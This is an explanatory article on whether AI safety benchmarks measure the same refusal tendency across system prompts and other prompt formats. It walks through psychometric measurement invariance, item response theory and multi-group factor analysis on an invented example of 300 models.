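# Testing whether AI safety evaluations measure the same construct across prompt formats

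## What it means for a safety test to measure the same thing under two prompt formats

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or requests and a rule for scoring the replies. The result is usually a rate, either the share of harmful requests that a model refused or the share of harmless ones that it refused by mistake. Developers and buyers use these rates to decide which models to release or purchase. But the rates also depend on the instructions that precede a request, the layout of the text, the kind of answer the evaluator asks for and the choice of words. Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, has methods for deciding whether a test still measures the same attribute after such a change, a property called measurement invariance.

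Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to two models, A and B, with the system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) "You are a helpful assistant." A refuses 80 of the requests and B refuses 70. The evaluator then repeats the test with a system prompt that describes the user as a security professional. A now refuses 60 and B still refuses 70, so A looks safer in the first test and B looks safer in the second.

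Several things could explain these figures. A may have become more willing to help with harmful requests when told that its users are professionals. Or some of the requests may have changed meaning. If 20 of them ask for malicious code, a security professional who sends them may be doing ordinary work, and a model that answers them has not become less safe in any general sense. The scoring could also be at fault. Under the new system prompt, A might still withhold the dangerous details but replace "I can't help with that" with a page of advice on defending a network, which a program that searches for stock refusal phrases would count as compliance. The totals would be the same in each case, so the only way to tell which explanation is right is to read the replies to individual requests.

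In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), all 13 models refused more readily under real system prompts that favoured refusing than under ones that favoured answering. Such a shift need not change the models' ranking if they all move by similar amounts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) did find changes in ranking, but for a different kind of score, an index of whether a model registers that it is being tested, computed from its internal activations. The model itself explained only a small share of the variance in that index. Most of the rest came from the interaction between model and prompt, meaning that different prompts ranked the models differently. Averaging over more prompts can fix such a comparison, but averaging over more test questions cannot.

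### How a benchmark turns replies into a rate

Each request in a benchmark is called an item. The evaluator sends every item to the model and passes the response to a judge, usually another language model, which labels the response safe or unsafe. The score is the proportion of responses labeled safe.

A model's pass rate on HarmBench, a widely used set of about 400 requests, depends on many choices about what to ask and how to grade the responses. Some items ask for something harmful outright, some embed the request in a longer scenario, and some ask for copyrighted text. HELM Safety, a public suite that includes HarmBench, has two language models grade each response on a five-point rubric and averages their grades. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, reanalysed these data for 81 evaluated models and counted a response as a pass only when both grading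 models gave it a perfect grade. The average pass rate was 0.67. A more lenient cut-off could only have raised that rate for the same responses.

Benchmarks also differ in how they judge responses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers eight benchmarks, including one refusal benchmark scored by matching strings and another scored by a trained classifier. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and concluded that organisations' safety results are hard to compare because their protocols, judges and reporting conventions differ so much. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

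The prompt format is everything in or around an item's wording that can change without changing the item's intent. It has four main parts.

| Part | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions before the user's message | "You are a helpful assistant" or "Decline anything that could cause harm" |
| Chat template | Special tokens and layout that mark who is speaking | The speaker markers that a model saw in training, or the plain word "User" |
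| Answer format | The kind of reply the evaluator asks for | A free written reply, or a choice between the letters A and B |
| Surface wording | The phrasing of the item itself | "How do I pick a lock?" or "How can someone open a lock without its key?" |

A single experiment normally fixes all four, often without comment. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) describes its setup in unusual detail. The system prompt held a short fictional biography and a request to answer with one letter or number. The user's message held the questionnaire's instructions, one item, the list of answer codes and the closing word "Answer:". Llama 2 received these in its own chat template, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received them through OpenAI's interface as messages labelled by role. When a reply matched none of the answer codes, the researchers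 entered a 3, the midpoint of the scale. This is a scoring rule, but how often it applies depends on the answer format.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of the prompt separately in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models under five different personas, and wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the symbols for the answer options. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For a substantial share of items, these supposedly neutral changes accounted for more of the explained variation than the personas. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and the questions concerned personality, so the proportions may not hold for refusals by frontier models. The same design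 can still be applied to safety tests, where saying only that "the prompt changed" doesn't identify which part affected the answers.

### Construct, latent trait and the definition of invariance

A construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It can't be observed directly. An analyst instead uses a table of which models passed which items to estimate a latent trait, which is each model's position on a statistical scale. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) explain in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* that a respondent can receive a score on a latent variable but never on a construct, which gets its meaning from a theory. A high trait estimate on HarmBench is therefore evidence of a tendency to refuse harmful requests only if that tendency drives the responses. Stewart and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from the psychometrician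 Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. This is harder for safety constructs to meet because they often lack an agreed definition. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested construct.

The standard definition of measurement invariance comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Gideon Mellenbergh. Let $X$ be the observed responses, $W$ the latent trait and $V$ a variable that sorts respondents into groups. The responses are measurement invariant with respect to $V$ if

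$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w) \quad \text{for all } (x, w, v),$$

where $F$ is the probability distribution of the responses. In words, once we know a respondent's trait, learning its group tells us nothing more about how it will respond. Meredith had attributes such as sex, ethnicity and age in mind for $V$, but remarked that its precise nature is immaterial. It can just as well stand for the prompt format. If a model with a given tendency to refuse has a 70% chance of refusing a certain request under one system prompt, then a model with the same tendency must have a 70% chance under the other.

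The definition covers the whole distribution of responses, not just the average. This matters in practice because, as Meredith notes, equally qualified applicants from two groups have unequal chances of clearing a cut-off if one group's scores vary more around the same average. Two equally safe models would likewise have unequal chances of meeting a release threshold if the format of one model's test made its scores noisier.

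What invariance leaves free is the trait itself. The distribution of scores in a group is

$$F(x \mid v) = \int F(x \mid w, v)\, dF(w \mid v),$$

and a change of format can alter either part of the integral. If only $F(w \mid v)$ changes, the models have moved on the trait and the test has recorded it. If $F(x \mid w, v)$ changes, the link between trait and response has shifted, and a difference in scores no longer translates into a difference in the trait. Psychometricians test this link at several levels of strictness, from the same general structure up to the same numerical parameters.

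Meredith warns that invariance between men and women does not guarantee invariance once a researcher divides each sex by age. Similarly, a benchmark might be invariant between runs with and without a system prompt, but not once the evaluator groups the system prompts by content.

### A true difference and a difference in how items work

Groups can score differently on a test without the test being biased. The chapter *Differential Item Functioning* lists three possible sources of a gap: a real difference in the attribute, items that pick up an unintended attribute, and differences in how the test was administered. Only the last two count as bias. Test developers call the overall gap "impact" and use "differential item functioning" (DIF) for a gap on an item that remains after matching respondents on the attribute. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, summarize the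 distinction as the need to compare the comparable.

Models must be matched on how strongly they refuse because a gap in overall pass rates can appear without DIF. Suppose strongly refusing models pass an item 90% of the time and weakly refusing models pass it 40% of the time, whoever built them. If 80% of developer X's models and 30% of developer Y's are in the strong group, X's models pass the item 80% of the time and Y's 55%. This gap comes entirely from X having a larger share of strongly refusing models, so the item shows no DIF. If strongly refusing models from X passed 90% of the time and equally strong models from Y only 70%, the item would show DIF, even if the two developers had the same average score.

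With prompt formats there is a complication, and much of the later analysis turns on it. Item response theory, a family of models that Stewart and colleagues use, expresses the chance that model $i$ passes item $j$ as

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's trait, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, $a_j$ is its discrimination (how sharply the item separates models with high and low trait values), and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a new system prompt adds the same amount $\delta$ to every $\theta_i$. The probabilities are then the same as if the traits had not changed and every item had become easier by $\delta$. More pass and fail data cannot distinguish these two explanations, because the trait estimates come from the same responses. The analyst has to assume that certain items,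 called anchor items, work identically in both formats, and then measure the remaining items against them.

The statistics can therefore detect uneven changes across items. If A's 20 lost refusals in the opening example are spread over all kinds of requests, the simplest explanation is a general change in A's willingness to refuse. If all 20 concern malicious code, those items have behaved differently from the rest, but the cause is still unknown. The requests may have become legitimate in context, or A may have a separate disposition to trust people who claim professional status, which the other 80 items don't measure. Meredith thought that item bias usually comes from this second kind of cause, latent variables irrelevant to what the test's makers wanted to measure. Stewart and colleagues also caution that a DIF flag does not establish why a difference occurs. A scoring fault is easier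 to isolate because an evaluator can have a second judge, or a person, regrade the same replies.

### Comparing one model across formats, and several models within one

Comparing formats and comparing models require separate evidence of invariance, which means that the test measures the same construct in each group being compared. The statement "A became less safe under the new system prompt" compares one model across two formats, so it requires invariance across formats. "B is safer than A under the new system prompt" compares two models in one format, so it requires invariance across the models or the developers that built them.

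A test can support comparisons between models without supporting comparisons between formats, or the reverse. If a system prompt turns requests for malicious code into routine work for every model alike, models tested under that prompt can be compared with one another, but not with their own scores without it. If one developer trains its models to refuse copyrighted text as a matter of legal policy, the copyright items will work differently for that developer's models in every format. Comparisons between developers are then suspect, although each model can still be compared with itself across formats.

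Research on people has the same two problems. In *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) distinguish invariance across occasions within one person from invariance across persons on one occasion. In their example, a questionnaire on day-to-day agreeableness might also pick up the respondent's mood, so one person's series of answers would mix the two. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* also treats the format as the group, examining whether a questionnaire on tobacco dependence is invariant between screen and paper.

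For language models, it is less obvious what counts as a respondent. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different member. The choice matters because the statistics need variation between respondents. When they gave a questionnaire to a model without assigning it a persona, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at settings that make output more random. Studies of safety benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by treating each model as one respondent, but this leaves them with small samples of often closely related models. Stewart and colleagues, for example, compared developers using 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

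### From school tests to language models

These methods come from educational testing and from research across countries and cultures. The Educational Testing Service, a large US test publisher, was screening items for DIF by the early 1990s. International comparisons raised the same concern on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues examine 21 comparisons between countries on the 1999 TIMSS mathematics test, where translation, curriculum and familiarity with the response format could all affect scores even when mathematical ability was the same. The effect of an unfamiliar response format closely resembles the problem of prompt format in testing language models.

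The methods reached language models through personality questionnaires. By 2023 many researchers were giving these to chatbots and reporting the results as the models' personalities. Sühr and colleagues tested whether that reading was sound. On a 50-item questionnaire they compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million human respondents, and found that the models tended to agree with opposite statements, claiming to be both introverted and extraverted. On the five-point scale this bias ran from 0.6 for GPT-4 to 1.5 for the other two, against an average near zero for people. (GPT-4's figure was still within the human range, above 89% of respondents.)

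They then gave the models a second questionnaire, the BFI-2, under 100 different personas and tried to recover the five personality factors it is designed to measure. In a factor model, each item's score is a weighted sum of a few latent traits plus noise, and the weights are called loadings. The five-factor model fitted every language model's answers badly. On the comparative fit index, where 0.95 or more counts as acceptable, the highest score was GPT-4's 0.58. Yet GPT-4 scored above 0.9 on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely a test's items vary together. That value would normally reassure a test developer, but items can vary together without measuring what their author intended.

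The next step would have been a multi-group factor analysis, in which the analyst forces the loadings and other parameters to be equal across groups and checks whether the fit gets worse. Sühr and colleagues could not run one because the comparison makes sense only if the factor model fits adequately within each group, and none of their factor models did so for any language model.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to this whole line of work because good fit and invariance are hard to achieve even with human data. The 2023 results partly support this objection. With one factor per trait, human answers scored 0.79 on the same index and GPT-4's scored 0.78. But a more elaborate model, with sub-factors and an allowance for agreeing with everything, came close to acceptable fit for people and did not converge for the language models. The objection is also specifically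 to using the statistics to grade how well a language model imitates human personality. Yet a questionnaire that fits badly in both groups still gives no reason to compare their scores.

To find out what the questionnaires do measure in language models, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) later gave 45 of them to 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in scores, even though the questionnaires were meant to measure quite different things. This component partly reflected how readily a model endorses statements about having inner experiences. The researchers also told the models to answer as a typical human would, and picked out the items on which this instruction reduced disagreement between models. A score weighted towards those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Much of the difference between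 models under the neutral prompt was therefore tied to how the prompt framed the respondent, and had little to do with the traits named on the questionnaires.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue for tests designed for AI systems from the start, and extend the question of invariance from comparisons between humans and models to comparisons among models. Safety benchmarks already meet the first demand, because their developers wrote the requests for language models and use no human norms. They still face the obstacle that stopped the 2023 analysis. A factor model must fit the refusals under each of two system prompts separately before anyone can test whether the refusals have the same structure under both.

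## Multi-group factor analysis, worked through on refusals under two system prompts

The usual method for that test is multi-group factor analysis, which Sühr and colleagues could not run. The analyst sets more of the parameters equal across groups at each step. A clear loss of fit at one step suggests that the parameters equated at that step differ between groups.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 300 language models each answer the same 100 harmful requests twice, once under each system prompt. The neutral prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The cautious prompt adds "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default", the kind of instruction that *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* gives as an example. A judge labels each response as a refusal or not. Twenty of the requests ask for malicious code. The evaluator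 wants to know whether the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests rose under the cautious prompt, and by how much.

### The factor model for yes/no responses

The weighted sum in an ordinary factor model suits a rating scale better than a refusal that either happens or doesn't. For yes/no items, analysts assume a hidden continuous quantity behind each response, $\lambda\eta + \varepsilon$, and a refusal occurs when it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the noise $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, then

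$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi(\lambda\eta - \tau).$$

Here $\eta$ is the model's trait, its tendency to refuse harmful requests under the prompt in question. The loading $\lambda$ measures how strongly the trait is linked to refusing this request. The threshold $\tau$ is the level that $\lambda\eta$ must reach before refusal becomes more likely than not, so the model refuses more readily when $\tau$ is lower. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The item response formula is nearly the same model with a slightly different curve, in which $\lambda$ corresponds to discrimination and $\tau/\lambda$ to difficulty.

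A model whose trait is 0.5 under the neutral prompt refuses a request with $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0$ with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. If the cautious prompt raises the trait by 0.5 and leaves the item's parameters unchanged, the probability becomes $\Phi(1.0)$, or 84%. If the request is for malicious code and the cautious prompt also lowers its threshold by 0.5, perhaps because models are often unsure whether code is dangerous, the probability becomes $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%. The last nine percentage points come from the lower threshold for this kind of request, not from a stronger general tendency to refuse.

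If all 100 requests start from the same values and the 20 code requests behave this way, the model's refusal rate rises from 69% to 86%. About 15 points of that rise come from the trait, and about 1.8 are inflation from the code requests. The inflation also depends on where a model starts. A model whose trait goes from −1 to −0.5 gains 3.8 extra points, while one that goes from 2 to 2.5 gains only 0.1, because it was already refusing nearly everything. The code requests therefore narrow the gap between those two models by about 3.7 points.

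### What each level holds equal

The levels of invariance form a ladder. Each one keeps the constraints of the level before it and adds another.

| Level | Added constraint | What the analyst may then compare across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Same number of traits, and the same items depend on each | The general structure only |
| Metric | Equal loadings | How widely the models spread on the trait |
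| Scalar, or threshold | Equal thresholds | The average trait, with a proviso for yes/no items |
| Strict | Equal noise (residual) variances | Raw refusal rates |

In the constructed case, the configural model has 400 item parameters, a loading and a threshold for each request under each prompt. The trait has no natural unit, so the analyst sets its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 under both prompts. The configural model would fail if, say, under the neutral prompt the language models that refused malicious code were the same ones that refused to reproduce copyrighted text, but under the cautious prompt they were not. A single trait would then describe only the refusals under the neutral prompt.

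The metric model constrains the 100 loadings to be equal across prompts. This gives the trait a common unit, so the analyst can estimate its variance under the cautious prompt instead of fixing it. The model adds 100 equalities and frees one parameter, for a net 99 constraints. Equal loadings would not hold if the cautious prompt led models to refuse every weapons request automatically, because those requests would no longer distinguish models with a strong tendency to refuse from those with a weak one.

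The scalar model also equates the 100 thresholds across the two prompts and frees the trait's mean under the cautious prompt, which again adds a net 99 constraints. The 20 code requests should fail this step. If the scalar model holds, the estimated mean under the cautious prompt is the change in the average tendency to refuse.

The formula for yes/no items fixes the noise variance at 1, but a cautious prompt might make some refusals more erratic. With a variance of $\theta$, the probability of refusal becomes $\Phi\big((\lambda\eta - \tau)/\sqrt{\theta}\big)$. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1.5 lowers the refusal rate in the example from 69% to 63%, even though the trait, loading and threshold are unchanged. Raw refusal rates are therefore comparable only under strict invariance, as Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) explain in *Does strict invariance matter?* In their simulations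 with yes/no items, three of ten items had noisier responses in one group. Comparing average scores then produced a false difference between two equal groups up to 18% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

Yes/no data also contain too little information to distinguish a noisier item from one with a weaker loading. If an item's loading, threshold and noise standard deviation all double, its refusal probabilities stay the same. An analyst who lets the noise variances differ between groups can therefore set each item's loading equal across groups without worsening the fit, so the metric model is equivalent to the configural model. For this reason, *Measurement Invariance*, a technical note for the statistics program Mplus, lists only the configural and scalar models for binary items under weighted least squares, the estimation method that lets these variances differ. Under maximum likelihood,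 the variances are fixed at one in every group, so the metric model can be tested, but unequal noise will then look like unequal loadings and thresholds.

The scalar model has a related weakness. It can't determine the size of a change in the trait unless the analyst also equates the noise. In the constructed case, where every threshold starts at 0, a trait of 0.5 with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a trait of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 both give a 69% refusal rate. Tse and colleagues found that scalar models with free noise variances converged less than 51% of the time on yes/no data and produced false differences in up to 30% of cases. Equating the variances wherever they were truly equal brought the error rate back to normal. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites Tse and colleagues for the rule that threshold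 invariance is the usual standard for language models' responses. That rule works for graded responses, but given Tse and colleagues' results, refusals recorded as yes or no need the stricter condition of equal noise variances too.

Graded labels would also make differences between groups easier to detect. Tse and colleagues analysed a seven-item questionnaire about whether crying is helpful, which 210 students had answered on a five-point scale. One item worked differently for men and women, but when they collapsed the answers into two categories, the difference no longer showed and the scale appeared strictly invariant. A safety evaluator who turns a five-point harmfulness rating into pass or fail risks losing the same kind of information.

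### Comparing the fit

Analysts usually use three statistics to judge whether a step has worsened the fit too much. The chi-square statistic measures how far the response patterns in the data are from those the model implies. Adding constraints can only increase it, so the analyst tests whether the increase is larger than chance would produce given the number of constraints, which is 99 at the scalar step here. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and equals 0 for a perfect fit.

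Researchers commonly accept a fall in CFI of up to 0.010 and a rise in RMSEA of up to 0.015. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) state these limits in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, a study of questionnaire answers simulated by a language model. Other researchers use different limits for categorical items. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*, which examines a risk assessment for men on parole, allows RMSEA to rise by up to 0.05 at the metric step, but at the scalar step it allows a rise of only 0.01 and a fall in CFI of 0.002. If CFI fell from 0.960 to 0.955 when the evaluator equated the thresholds, the cautious prompt would pass under the first set of limits but fail under the second.

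The disagreement arises because the common limits come from simulations with continuous scores, and *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that they often work poorly with ordered categories. Its simulations used scales of three, five and seven points with at least 200 respondents, so the newer advice doesn't cover yes/no items or samples as small as the handful of models in a typical safety study.

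The chi-square test has a firmer theoretical basis than the fit indices but is not much safer. *Inequality in socio-emotional skills*, which compares two cohorts of British children, notes that the test rejects invariance too readily in large samples and complex models, and that the fit indices have no known sampling distribution. In *Evaluating model fit with ordered categorical data within a measurement invariance framework*, Sass, Schmitt and Marsh simulated 342 conditions and found that the false alarm rate depended on the estimation method. Kite, Jorgensen and Chen report in *Random Permutation Testing Applied to Measurement Invariance Testing with Ordered-Categorical Indicators* that even the corrected test gives too many false alarms when thresholds are asymmetric, unless the samples are quite large. Refusals of harmful requests are likely to have very asymmetric thresholds, since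 most models refuse most such requests.

Kite and colleagues propose shuffling the group labels many times and refitting the factor models each time to see how large the chi-square difference gets when the labels are random. An evaluator comparing two system prompts would have to swap the labels within each language model, so that every language model still contributes one set of answers per prompt.

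The statistics can also disagree on the same data. In the crying questionnaire, CFI was 0.99 for the configural, metric and scalar models, yet the chi-square test rejected the scalar step with a p-value of 0.002. It seems wiser to convert any threshold differences back into refusal rates than to rely on a cutoff. Inflation of 1.8 points matters little if the evaluator is reporting a 17-point rise, but it matters a great deal when comparing two models that are one point apart.

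### A shift common to every threshold

As with the item response formula, a uniform change in the items looks the same as a change in the trait, and neither better statistics nor larger samples would remove this limit. Suppose the cautious prompt leaves the trait of every model unchanged but lowers the threshold of each item $j$ by $\lambda_j\delta$. For a model $i$, the probability of refusing item $j$ is then

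$$\Phi\big(\lambda_j\eta_i - (\tau_j - \lambda_j\delta)\big) = \Phi\big(\lambda_j(\eta_i + \delta) - \tau_j\big).$$

The left side represents items that have become easier to refuse, and the right side represents a trait that has risen by $\delta$ in every model. Because the noise is the same on both sides, any complete pattern of 100 responses has the same probability under both.

A scalar model always gives the description on the right, because it equates the thresholds and leaves the mean of the trait free. The free mean absorbs a common shift in the thresholds, so the scalar step adds 99 constraints instead of 100. A system prompt that raises refusal through such a shift will therefore pass the invariance test, and the output will show a higher average tendency to refuse.

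When all loadings equal 1, as in the constructed case, the undetectable shift is the same for every threshold. When loadings are unequal, the shift must be proportional to them to be undetectable. If every threshold fell by 0.5, an item with a loading of 0.5 would look as though the trait had risen by 1, and an item with a loading of 2 as though it had risen by 0.25. No single change in the trait fits both items, so enough data would distinguish the threshold shift from a change in the trait.

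Wu and Estabrook (2016), in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*, work out in general which transformations of the parameters leave the probability of every response pattern unchanged. An analyst has to fix some parameters arbitrarily to identify the configural model. They warn that these choices, though harmless at that stage, can become real restrictions once the analyst adds equality constraints, so two analysts who made different choices may reach different conclusions from the same data. An evaluator should therefore report which parameters the software fixed by default.

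Testing the same models under both prompts does not resolve the ambiguity, because the answer depends on how the construct is defined. If the construct is a disposition fixed by training, a model's trait can't change between system prompts, so any common shift must lie in the items. If the construct is the tendency of a model together with its instructions, the cautious prompt has raised the trait itself. Either definition is reasonable, though a developer deciding whether to ship a product with that system prompt would presumably want the second. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, describes the same difficulty for tests of ability, because a prompt, unlike grouping variables such as sex or nationality, can change both the difficulty of the task and the capability of the model.

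Anchor items help only if there is some outside reason to trust them. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compares Black and White Americans on yes/no questions about raising children, and its analysis relies on four anchor items that could reasonably be expected to work alike in both groups. If a system prompt said only "Take extra care with code", requests unrelated to code would be plausible anchors. But an instruction to refuse whenever in doubt applies to every request, so none is an obvious anchor.

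### When some thresholds differ

If the scalar model fails, the analyst can keep most of the equalities and release the rest, which is called partial invariance. Usually, the analyst uses software to find the equality constraint that worsens the fit most, frees that parameter and refits the model, repeating these steps until the fit is acceptable. With the crying questionnaire, Tse and colleagues had to free one threshold of one item, and then also let that item's noise variance differ. They could then compare the average trait of men and women, but advised against comparing the raw scores.

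In the constructed case, the procedure should free the thresholds of the 20 code requests. The remaining 80 requests then determine the common scale, and the estimated rise in the trait is 0.5, which is correct. The evaluator can report both that rise and the extra effect on code requests, and the extra effect may well be the more useful finding.

Opinions differ on how many items must stay equal. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* relies on earlier work suggesting that two per trait are enough, and on a simulation that gave unbiased results with up to 80% of items unequal. Those results assume that the analyst has freed the right items. Tse and colleagues caution that the step-by-step search may not find the true model when many items differ. In the authoritarianism study, thresholds differed systematically between Black and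 White respondents in all four surveys, and the analysis also settled for partial invariance.

The search also favours the larger group of items, because it keeps as many equalities as possible. Suppose the cautious prompt raises the trait by 0.5 and also lowers the thresholds of 80 items by 0.5, leaving the other 20 unchanged. With the 80 items as the standard, the estimated rise in the trait will be 1.0, and the other 20 items will appear to have become harder to refuse. The proof above applies here too, because the two accounts imply the same probabilities. Only an argument about what the requests ask for can show which group of items should be the standard.

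Alignment is a second response to failure, designed for comparisons among many groups, where freeing parameters one at a time becomes unwieldy. It starts with the configural model, in which all loadings and thresholds are free, and then chooses the mean and variance of the trait in each group to minimise, roughly, the sum of the square roots of the remaining differences in item parameters between groups. This penalises many small differences more heavily than a few large ones, so the method tends to produce solutions in which most items match across groups and a few clearly don't.

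In the original version of the constructed case, 80 items appear to shift by 0.5 and the 20 code requests by 1.0. Ordinary averaging would put the rise in the trait at 0.6, which leaves a small discrepancy in every item, and the square roots of these discrepancies sum to about 38. A rise of 0.5 leaves a discrepancy of 0.5 in each of the 20 code requests and none elsewhere, which lowers the sum to about 14. Alignment therefore gives an estimate of 0.5. It would suit an evaluator with dozens of system prompts, but with two prompts and one trait it adds little to partial invariance, and it depends on the same assumption that most items are sound.

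### The same models under both prompts

Multi-group analysis assumes that the groups contain different respondents. Here the same 300 models appear in both groups, so a two-group analysis treats their 600 sets of answers as if they came from 600 different models.

Psychologists face the same problem when they test people repeatedly. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* describes the common solution of fitting a single model to one wide table. In the constructed case, the table would have 300 rows, one per language model, and 200 columns, one for each request under each prompt. The factor model has two traits, which may correlate: the tendency to refuse under the neutral prompt and the tendency to refuse under the cautious one. The analyst sets the loadings and thresholds of matching columns equal, in the same order as before.

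The noise terms of matching columns must also be free to correlate. Suppose a developer trained its model on a request much like item 12. The model will refuse item 12 under both prompts, whatever its general tendency, so its noise term for that item will be high both times. If the analyst assumes that the two terms are independent, the resemblance will distort other estimates in the factor model, most likely by inflating the correlation between the two traits. Letting the noise terms correlate adds 100 parameters, one per request.

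Pairing can also make the estimate of the average change more precise. If the models' traits under the two prompts correlate at 0.9 and have equal variance, the standard error of the average change, ignoring measurement error, is about a third of what the formula for separate groups would give. An evaluator who ignores the pairing may therefore miss a real change in the trait.

### Few models, shared lineages and near-universal refusal

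A sample of 300 models would be unusually large. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* has 13, and Stewart and colleagues had 81. Cipriani and colleagues quote a common guideline for developing questionnaires, which is to have ten respondents per draft item, or at least about 300 in all. At ten models per request, a benchmark of 100 requests would need 1,000 models. The wide table would need even more, because weighted least squares works from the pairwise correlations between columns, and its 200 columns have 19,900 of these.

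Running each model many times gives a more precise refusal rate for each model, but it adds no new models, and the factor analysis needs differences between models. Lin calls the mistake of counting repeated runs as a larger sample pseudoreplication, and recommends either averaging the runs or using statistics that allow for clustering.

The models are not independent either. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found that tendencies to refuse and comply were stable within families across generations and sizes. Five Llama models therefore provide less information than five models from separate developers. Models from different companies can also be related. For example, the 13 models in the system prompt study include two Llama models and a DeepSeek model distilled into a Llama.

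One check is to refit the factor model, leaving out one developer family at a time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this for a 240-item questionnaire given to 25 models from 17 families. All five factors closely resembled the originals in 13 of the 17 refits, but dropping families that made up 12–16% of the sample disturbed the structure. Long tests are also a problem because CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor grows. A 30-item version of the questionnaire reached a CFI of 0.813, which is well below the usual standard for acceptable fit.

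A factor can also fit well because the results share a cause other than the intended construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor models to results on a set of reasoning tasks and found that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. A single factor behind refusals might likewise reflect which developer trained the model. That factor could be perfectly invariant across the two prompts without being the tendency the evaluator meant to measure.

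A more basic problem arises when every model refuses a request under the cautious prompt. The request then has no correlation with anything, and its threshold could be any sufficiently low number. This will happen often. If 80 models each refuse a request 99% of the time, the chance that all of them refuse it is about 45%. Sühr and colleagues found a similar lack of variation with personality questionnaires. Dropping such requests lets the analysis run, but it may remove the ones that the cautious prompt affected most. Graded labels help only if responses fall into every grade, because an empty category also stopped the statistical models from converging in simulations by Tse and colleagues.

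With samples this size, an evaluator could reasonably test about a dozen varied requests, or use methods that need less data. For example, Mantel-Haenszel tests examine one item at a time after matching models on their total score, and multi-group item response models can pool information across items.

### The nearest published studies

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full sequence of configural, metric and scalar models on refusals under different system prompts or chat templates. Several studies come close in different ways.

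*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* has data suited to this analysis. It crosses eight types of system prompt with three levels of clarity while keeping the requests fixed, and ten open-weight models answered 850 requests from two safety benchmarks. But it compares refusal rates pooled over requests and does not test whether each request measures the trait in the same way under each prompt. In its results, all 13 models became more ready to refuse under refusal-favouring prompts. Either a rise in the trait or a common fall in the thresholds would produce this pattern.

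The University of Washington thesis does treat prompts as groups. It analyses the responses of five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations, which differ in features such as the order and formatting of the answer options. The analysis separates the main effect of each prompt feature from the remaining effects on single tasks, much as the example here separates a general shift from changes specific to the 20 code requests. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive than others. A small set of tasks also changed in difficulty in ways specific to each task, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. Using thousands of prompts makes up for the shortage of models in this analysis, although five models are too few to say much about models in general.

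Researchers have run the full sequence of invariance tests on questionnaires. Cipriani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini impersonate about 300 British adults in each of four studies and compared its answers with those of real people. Configural and metric invariance held throughout, but scalar invariance held only for the two questionnaires that the researchers had developed from simulated answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a related technique based on networks of items and varied how much detail the prompt included about the person the model was imitating. In all but one model, the items mostly stayed grouped into the same five personality traits when the prompt changed. No comparison between models and people reached metric invariance. In both papers the respondents are characters played by a language model, so neither shows how a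 population of models would behave.

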